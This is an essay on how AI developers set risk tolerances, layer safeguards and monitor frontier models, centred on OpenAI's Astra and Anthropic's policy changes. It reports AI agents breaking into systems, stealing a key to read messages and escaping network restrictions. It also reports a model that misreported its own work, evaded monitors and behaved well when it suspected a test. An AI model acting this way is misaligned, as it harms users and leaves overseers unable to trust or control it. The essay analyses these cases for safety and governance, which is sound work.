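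But the layers may fail for the same reason. Suppose 5% of attempts involve a topic that neither the training nor the classifier covers. Each layer still stops 90% overall, so it fails in only about 5.3% of the other attempts. The share that gets past both is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 = 5.3%

| Attempts that get past both layers through a shared weakness | Attempts stopped in total | Added deaths a year | Highest uplift within the tolerance |
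|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2 | 11-fold |
| 1% | 98.2% | 3.6 | 6.5-fold |
| 5% | 94.7% | 10.5 | 2.9-fold |
| 10% | 90% | 20 | 2-fold |

In the bottom row, the layers fail on exactly the same attempts, so the classifier adds no protection. The last column shows how far a developer can underestimate deaths by assuming the layers fail independently. A developer might release a model with an 11-fold uplift, expecting 20 added deaths a year. If 5% of attempts shared a weakness, the real figure would be about 105.

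If 1% of attempts get past every layer of safeguards for the same reason, even a dozen layers will let that 1% through. The developer then gains more from finding out what its safeguards have in common than from building another.

OpenAI's tests of Astra contain an example of overlapping safeguards. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, 18.8% of the time. A written policy telling it when to ask for the user's approval cut this to 8.0%, a fall of 57%. Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it, whereas a 57% fall would have brought it to about 1.4%. The most likely explanation is that Astra's training had already removed most of the mistakes that the policy prevents.

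OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two layers. This should help with flaws that come from the training data. But if both layers follow the same view of what is dangerous, an omission in that view will weaken both.

Safeguards also have to be switched on. After retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Those safeguards were off at the time because OpenAI was testing what its models could do.

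Near a threshold, the developer can also multiply the result by the chance that the model has crossed it. If that chance is 5%, a model without safeguards adds 0.05 × 200 = 10 expected deaths a year, which is within the tolerance. But if the model has crossed, the figure is 200 without safeguards and 2 with two independent layers. Good safeguards therefore make the outcome depend less on whether the model has crossed, which tests may be unable to determine.

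### What Astra's figures measure

OpenAI released Astra with several layers of protection. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to screen conversations and block dangerous answers, and restricted or banned suspicious accounts. Separate monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it seems to exceed its instructions.

In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The tests covered the model alone, without its classifiers or other protections, so the remaining 8.5% is not an estimate of the share of real attackers who would succeed against Astra. Those other layers would cut the success rate of the test prompts to 0.85% if they independently stopped 90% of what got past the model, but would leave it at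 8.5% if they shared all the model's weaknesses.

The comparison with Sol also exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to beat earlier versions, so Sol was bound to do badly. In the most severe biology category, Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts and Sol 10.3%, but Sol certainly doesn't answer nine in ten dangerous biology questions in ordinary use. Half the prompts came from an attacker model not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise familiar tricks. Real attackers may still try something that neither attacker model produced.

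Refusal rates also measure responses to single requests, whereas a serious attack takes many. OpenAI argues that someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help, so one bad answer matters less. A universal jailbreak is an exception because it works on many different requests, so an attacker only has to find it once. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any such model, and aims to make them take a lot of time and resources to find. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits, and it added protections against them. Four outside organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

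SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. This is well below the 98.2% from OpenAI's own biology test, even though OpenAI's test left out the other safeguards. The result therefore depends heavily on who chooses the questions. In SecureBio's testing, Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

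To study the danger from the model itself, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted vulnerable decoys (honeypots) nearby that a model could cheat by attacking. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI warns that it does not show Astra would respect every limit in real use. The test covered two decoys in one kind of exercise. Even if the tests were perfectly realistic, finding no attempts in 300 of them would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

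A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced this suspicion in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its short study were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. It found in September 2026 that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

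OpenAI also simulated ordinary work by having Astra continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without permission. Even at Astra's low rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags a day. Most would be far from catastrophic, and OpenAI saw no sign that any of the 34 belonged to a broader harmful plan.

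### What monitoring costs and how fast it works

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. The estimate was for internal work and varied widely between tasks. It doesn't measure how much harm monitoring prevents, but it is useful for deciding what is "reasonably practicable", because a company that already uses this much computing power for monitoring will find it hard to argue that a similar amount is impossible for its next model.

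A monitor also has to work quickly enough. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most urgent alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the alert came after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI warns that its monitoring of Astra in public use may also miss bad behaviour or act too late.

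Monitoring has also become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did, and that the model sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal long, complicated reasoning, so an elaborate plan should still be visible. But if training failed and the model acquired harmful goals, it would have a reason to avoid detection, which would make monitoring less effective too. A monitor that reliably catches accidental misbehaviour could therefore be much worse at catching deliberate misbehaviour. OpenAI treats the model's good behaviour as its main protection and monitoring as a backup.

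### A promised halt and a partial pause

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, it did something more limited.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume in stages under new controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. In August, it paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, with a few experimental runs still on hold, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

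OpenAI can argue that this kept its promise. The halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra had reached it. The halt also ends once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, though a separate rule requires it to apply safeguards during development. If the strict controls it announced in August counted as the Critical standard, OpenAI could continue any work that met them.

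But this defence would let a company end a halt immediately by writing a weak standard. OpenAI's framework also said that the company expected to update the text before any of its models became Critical, but OpenAI did not update it before rating Astra Critical. The September announcement comes closest to a public standard. It says that safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra's critical abilities, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These aims are sensible, but the announcement gives no permitted failure rate, so an outsider can't check whether OpenAI has met them.

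The partial pause may still have achieved much of what a full halt would have. A model under development is most dangerous when it can run code and reach other systems, and OpenAI restricted that kind of work. Stopping everything would also have delayed the tests that established what Astra could do. OpenAI said it prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the more secure systems. But it could have explained why it read "halt" so narrowly. If Astra is the precedent, "halt" now appears to mean pausing only the work that doesn't meet the new rules.

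The release decision is also hard to check, because OpenAI's public summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards describes many tests but gives no estimate of the total remaining risk. Readers can see that Astra's safeguards did better than Sol's in most of these tests, but they can't tell whether the safeguards are good enough for a more dangerous model.

### Between full release and none

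Trusted access is one option between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it entirely. It reserves the riskiest abilities for vetted users. For example, OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit with its standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders use these exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Without a programme like Daybreak Blue, OpenAI would have to block most of this defensive work or make the same help available to attackers.

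Trusted access makes vetting a critical safeguard. Suppose one of the 20 invented attackers gets into a trusted programme that has no other protection, while the other 19 face two independent layers. The impostor adds 10 expected deaths a year and the others together add 1.9, so the total is about 12 instead of 2. OpenAI considers stolen trusted accounts in its risk planning and continues to monitor vetted users. It also has a commercial reason to let more people in. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

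Staged release limits how many people are exposed to a mistake. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted internal use before making it more widely available to employees. It launched the public version with strict safeguards that it planned to relax later. Starting strict is safer because a developer can't take back help its model has already given an attacker.

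Each stage of a release is useful only if the developer can learn something from it and reverse course. In a few weeks of limited use, a developer might discover a common jailbreak or too many false alarms, but it would learn almost nothing about an attack that happens once in several decades. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do little to reverse the release, so staging helps much less.

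Delaying a model can be worthwhile if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI used the delay to strengthen its safeguards. Software makers can also use a delay to fix flaws the model has found, which permanently removes some opportunities for attackers. A delay achieves less in biology unless governments or companies use the time to improve defences such as vaccines. In either field, honest users lose the model's benefits while they wait, and a rival may release a similar model with weaker safeguards.

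### Setting out the argument in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing one forces a developer to explain how test results support its decision. OpenAI's framework lists claims from which a developer could build a safety case, though it doesn't require a full one. For misuse, the developer might argue that attackers can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would stop them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. For the model's own behaviour, it might argue that the model can't act alone, that it reliably behaves well, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the access needed to do harm.

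The argument for Astra is weakest on capability. OpenAI can't claim that the model is unable to act alone, because it rated Astra Critical largely for its ability to do so. Until 2025, OpenAI's confidence rested on such limitations. It must now rely more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. The honeypot results are encouraging but narrow evidence of good behaviour, and monitoring has become harder. Restricting the model's access is easier inside OpenAI than among customers who connect Astra to their own systems.

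A safety case also has to state how its claims combine. If a developer needs five claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance, the argument has only a 77% chance of holding. If either of two such claims would be enough, the chance is 99.75%. Developers tend to describe their safeguards as though any one layer would be enough. But the higher figure is correct only if each layer is sufficient by itself and the layers fail independently. Treating two 90% filters as a 99% filter relies on the same assumption of independence.

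A developer may write a safety case to justify a release it already wants. A neat structure can make weak evidence look stronger, and a safety case can't cover harms that its writers didn't think of. The developer can partly address these problems by specifying beforehand what would defeat the case, such as a universal jailbreak or a serious action that the monitors missed. The framework commits OpenAI to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but an explicit list of such findings would make that commitment harder to avoid.

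### A model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also did work that users had not authorised, without asking them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

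Some of the danger seems to have come with the model's improved ability to finish difficult tasks, which Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it may also treat a security restriction as an obstacle. Jain said the balance between persistence and staying within limits is difficult to find.

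OpenAI appears to have judged the residual risk too high, although it did not use those terms. It had already released one Critical model, so a high capability rating alone was not a reason to stop. The new model behaved worse, which weakened the layer OpenAI relies on most. In terms of the formula, the model would probably have made more harmful attempts of its own, leaving more for the monitors to catch.

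OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which is better evidence of restraint than a precaution that requires no sacrifice. But a model that misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. It was also under pressure over earlier misconduct by its agents. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several break-ins and more than 50 cases in which agents posted users' images to photo-sharing sites.

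Cancelling the release protected customers but did not remove the risk inside OpenAI, where both the Hugging Face break-in and the September training incident began. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate what had gone wrong and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. That may fix the problem, but it could also teach the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. In that case, a later version might meet OpenAI's standard while posing much the same risk.

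## Who sets the limit, who checks it and when it may move

The company that hopes to release a model usually also writes the threshold definition, runs the tests, judges unclear cases and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. This can lead it to underestimate the risk even if nobody lies. Suppose its staff calculate risk by multiplying the chance that the model has crossed a threshold, the number of likely attackers and the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. If each estimate is a quarter lower than a disinterested person's would be, the resulting risk figure is about 42% of what that person would calculate (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

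### Who decides inside the companies

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

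The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if marginal risk plays a major part in Anthropic's case for going ahead. This extra check is sensible because any company with dangerous competitors can argue that its own model adds little risk. But Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major part.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides what it means and receives reports of breaches. To limit this concentration of power, Anthropic lets staff report a breach anonymously or to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a board member is among those who receive any complaint about the officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

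OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on one report about a model's capabilities and another about its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that this committee would become independent, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter.

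At both companies, managers usually decide and directors supervise. The directors depend on staff for information, so they need a strong assessment team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What Anthropic stopped promising

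Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without safeguards that kept the model's risk acceptable, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced that promise with plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of others, recommendations for the whole industry, and commitments that depend on what competitors do.

A developer's own plans can fall well short of its recommendations for the industry. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers could reliably jailbreak a model or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to share policy advice with governments.

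Anthropic's argument for the change goes roughly like this:

1. Society's risk depends on all developers together, and no single company controls the total.
2. One company may be unable to build the safeguards that the most dangerous models need. RAND calls its fifth security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".
3. A company with an unconditional promise would therefore have to stop.
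4. Its competitors would carry on, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace.
5. The company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence others.
6. Governments have been slow to act and have shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth, so they are unlikely to solve the problem soon.

Keeping the promise could therefore leave the world less safe, though Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Openly changing the policy is better than keeping the old structure and defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, an option Anthropic thought would undermine the policy's purpose.

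How much a pause helps depends largely on how far ahead the company is. Take the invented attackers who make 20 attempts a year, and suppose each of them tries two companies' models. A careful company stops 90% of attempts to get help, its rival stops 50%, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently. The added deaths a year are:

both models give a 2-fold uplift: 20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) × 0.001 × 10,000 = 110

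the careful company's model gives an 11-fold uplift: 20 × (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.001) × 10,000 = 290

If the careful company withdraws its model, the rival's model still adds 100 deaths a year. The withdrawal therefore prevents only 10 deaths a year when the two models are equally capable, but 190 when the careful company's model is far ahead.

Anthropic's commitments about competitors partly follow this logic:

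| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Delay until it at least matches their overall reduction in risk |
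| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic defines "highly capable" as having crossed its threshold for automated research, so a model that could help design a pandemic agent but had not crossed that threshold would not trigger either of its promises to delay. In its November stock-market filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, based on models it expected to build. The first promise covers imminent models, so that promise may already apply if Anthropic also has clear evidence of a lead.

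The second promise requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless company keeps it from applying. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be only about 33%.

### Did Anthropic give up too much?

A critic could accept that unilateral pauses sometimes achieve little and still object to the change. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers and encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies. A team that can't launch without a safeguard has a stronger reason to finish it than a team that has only set a public goal to do so. Anthropic hopes to keep up the pressure through its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals on which it grades its own progress. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it, but that the goals are not hard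 commitments.

Every other developer can also make this argument. Each of five companies might correctly conclude that pausing alone would achieve little, even if a pause by all five would remove most of the danger. Anthropic can answer that its conditional commitments are meant to address this problem by letting careful companies slow down together. But if every company waits for strong evidence about the others, none will slow down first.

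A pause might also reduce a company's influence less than Anthropic fears. A company that delays its next model can keep selling its current ones and continue its safety research. OpenAI's partial pause in the summer of 2026 did not stop it from releasing Astra in early September. But such a short pause is poor evidence about a two-year pause, after which a company might be so far behind its competitors that it struggles to pay for its research.

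The best defence of the change is that a promise the company would break under pressure is harmful, because governments and competitors may rely on it. Anthropic clarified in April that it may pause even when none of its commitments about competitors applies.

These replies justify refusing to promise an open-ended pause, but not dropping every fixed delay. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to hold back for three months any model that crossed a threshold without the recommended safeguards, and then explain publicly why it was going ahead. This would set Anthropic back only a limited amount and give others time to respond.

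### If a competitor lowers its standards

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the competitor's.

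The last condition allows a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI were the careful company in the example with two equally capable models. It could weaken its safeguards until they stopped 51% of attempts instead of 90% and still be more protective than its rival. The added deaths would rise from 110 to 149 a year. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase. The public acknowledgement may be the most useful condition, because it would give outsiders a chance to object.

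The clause lets OpenAI do less if a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic promises to do more if its competitors turn out to be careful.

### Rewriting the framework

A company can also move a limit by removing a danger from its list. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped it in 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi disagreed, accepting that society would have to deal with much of the problem but denying that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

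European rules have partly reversed the decision. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess, so OpenAI covers it in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document about its legal duties. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI is working on a larger revision. On 18 August 2026, it said it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the framework mostly dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted in 2025 that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

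OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave some idea of the new approach on 28 September. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It regards a full safety case as a long-term aim and said it was working on a framework for these practices. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It rated the model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by late November.

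OpenAI is right to replace rules that no longer fit its models, but it will be writing the new limits while some of its models have yet to be judged. Outsiders may suspect that it chose the limits to suit those models, as they could with the changes Anthropic made shortly before Opus 4 and Mythos 5.

The companies' procedures for changing their rules don't remove the suspicion that a limit was loosened to clear a model already built. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. OpenAI presents material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework to the board's safety committee and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days of the update. A simple improvement would be to apply stricter limits immediately but looser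 ones only to models whose training starts after the announcement. A company could then still correct a bad threshold, but it couldn't use the correction to clear an existing model.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs defines "measurable" tiers for each kind of risk and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It also adds a safety margin because tests may not bring out the model's full capabilities, those capabilities may later grow, and safeguards may work less well than expected. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

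This procedure is much more complete than those most companies had adopted for themselves, but the company still chooses the criteria, so they may change little. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the wording of the Critical threshold almost exactly, including "many hardened real-world critical systems". The words "many" and "hardened" are no easier to measure in a legal document.

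The Code calls for at least one tier that the model being assessed has not reached, but OpenAI's framework has only three tiers for cyberattacks, and Astra meets the description of the third. OpenAI would presumably have to add a fourth.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Partly because of this law, OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm. The one in its Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the one in its Preparedness Framework.

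The California law therefore defines how severe a harm must be, but doesn't limit how likely it may be. A developer could comply by publishing a lax threshold and following it. The law might even encourage lax thresholds, because they are easier to comply with. This is a reason for lawmakers to set minimum requirements for what developers publish, since requiring publication alone can't prevent lax thresholds.

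New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor can find that a company skipped a test or ignored its own cut-off, but without a legal standard for acceptable risk, the auditor has no basis for saying that the cut-off was too high.

States can also sue developers, as California did with OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it comes too late to prevent the harm that prompted it.

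### Outside reviewers

Anthropic guarantees a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers need the trust's approval. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on similar companies for their income. They see everything Anthropic can legally show them, and they can publish their disagreements without confidential details.

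The main weakness is that reviewers' comments usually arrive after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days. It says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and trust consider the report.

Outside review has already proved useful. METR reviewed the staff survey on Opus 4.6 and found flaws that readers of the public report could hardly have noticed, because they did not have the survey questions.

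OpenAI has gone further by bringing assessors into the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that it would start with four organisations. ITPro describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings.
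- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training.

Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. This is far more access than an outside tester usually gets, and it should help them find failures that don't show up in a finished model.

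Critics compared the programme with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors had very narrow access. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

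The restriction on conversations matters because employees can tell an assessor things that records of a company's decisions may omit, such as a test that nobody ran or an objection that a manager dismissed. They are less likely to do this if their employer will hear about it first.

The programme also leaves a gap, because OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a biological or cyber threshold and whether the residual risk is acceptable. The assessors' published tasks cover only the behaviour of models and the quality of monitoring.

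Government testers don't sell the model, and they may have secret intelligence about people who might misuse it. Their results can also be less favourable than the developer's. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of Astra produced unauthorised attacks, while OpenAI's decoy tests, which used a different set-up, produced none. However, the institute can't block a release, and a government that wants its own companies to win may not be a neutral judge.

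### Should regulators choose the tolerance?

The main argument for having regulators set the limit is that the people who would die in an attack didn't choose OpenAI's board or Anthropic's trust, and most of them will never share in the profits. A regulator answers to elected politicians, can consult the public and can weigh benefits that don't appear in a company's accounts. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would ideally have a regulator define the risk threshold, as regulators already do for nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic also thinks its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which companies must make a safety argument and which arguments are good enough.

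A regulator can also limit the total risk from all developers, which a single company can't do. If society will accept 20 added deaths a year and twelve developers each decide that 20 is acceptable for their own models, the total could reach 240. A common limit would also weaken the collective-action argument, because a company could slow down knowing that its competitors had to do the same.

But regulators know much less about the models than developers do. They might set a limit that no test can check, or one that fits last year's systems. A strict rule based on a misunderstanding could block useful medical research without preventing any attacks. A weak rule could be worse than none if companies cited it to justify doing only the minimum. Countries might also choose different risk tolerances, which would give developers a reason to move to the most lenient country.

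These are serious problems, but most of them concern how to measure risk. A regulator can decide how much risk is tolerable without being the best at measuring it. Engineers know more than politicians about why aircraft fail, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how many passengers may die. A regulator could set the limit, share what it knows about attackers and require each developer to show that its thresholds and safeguards meet the limit. Independent experts would check each developer's argument.

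This division of work will be imperfect while estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, because a developer could satisfy almost any numerical limit by choosing convenient assumptions, and the regulator would struggle to prove the developer wrong. For now, regulators could use rules that need less technical knowledge. They could require every developer to publish how likely it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before safeguards apply, have an outside reviewer examine close cases before release, and forbid developers to loosen a threshold for a model they have already built.
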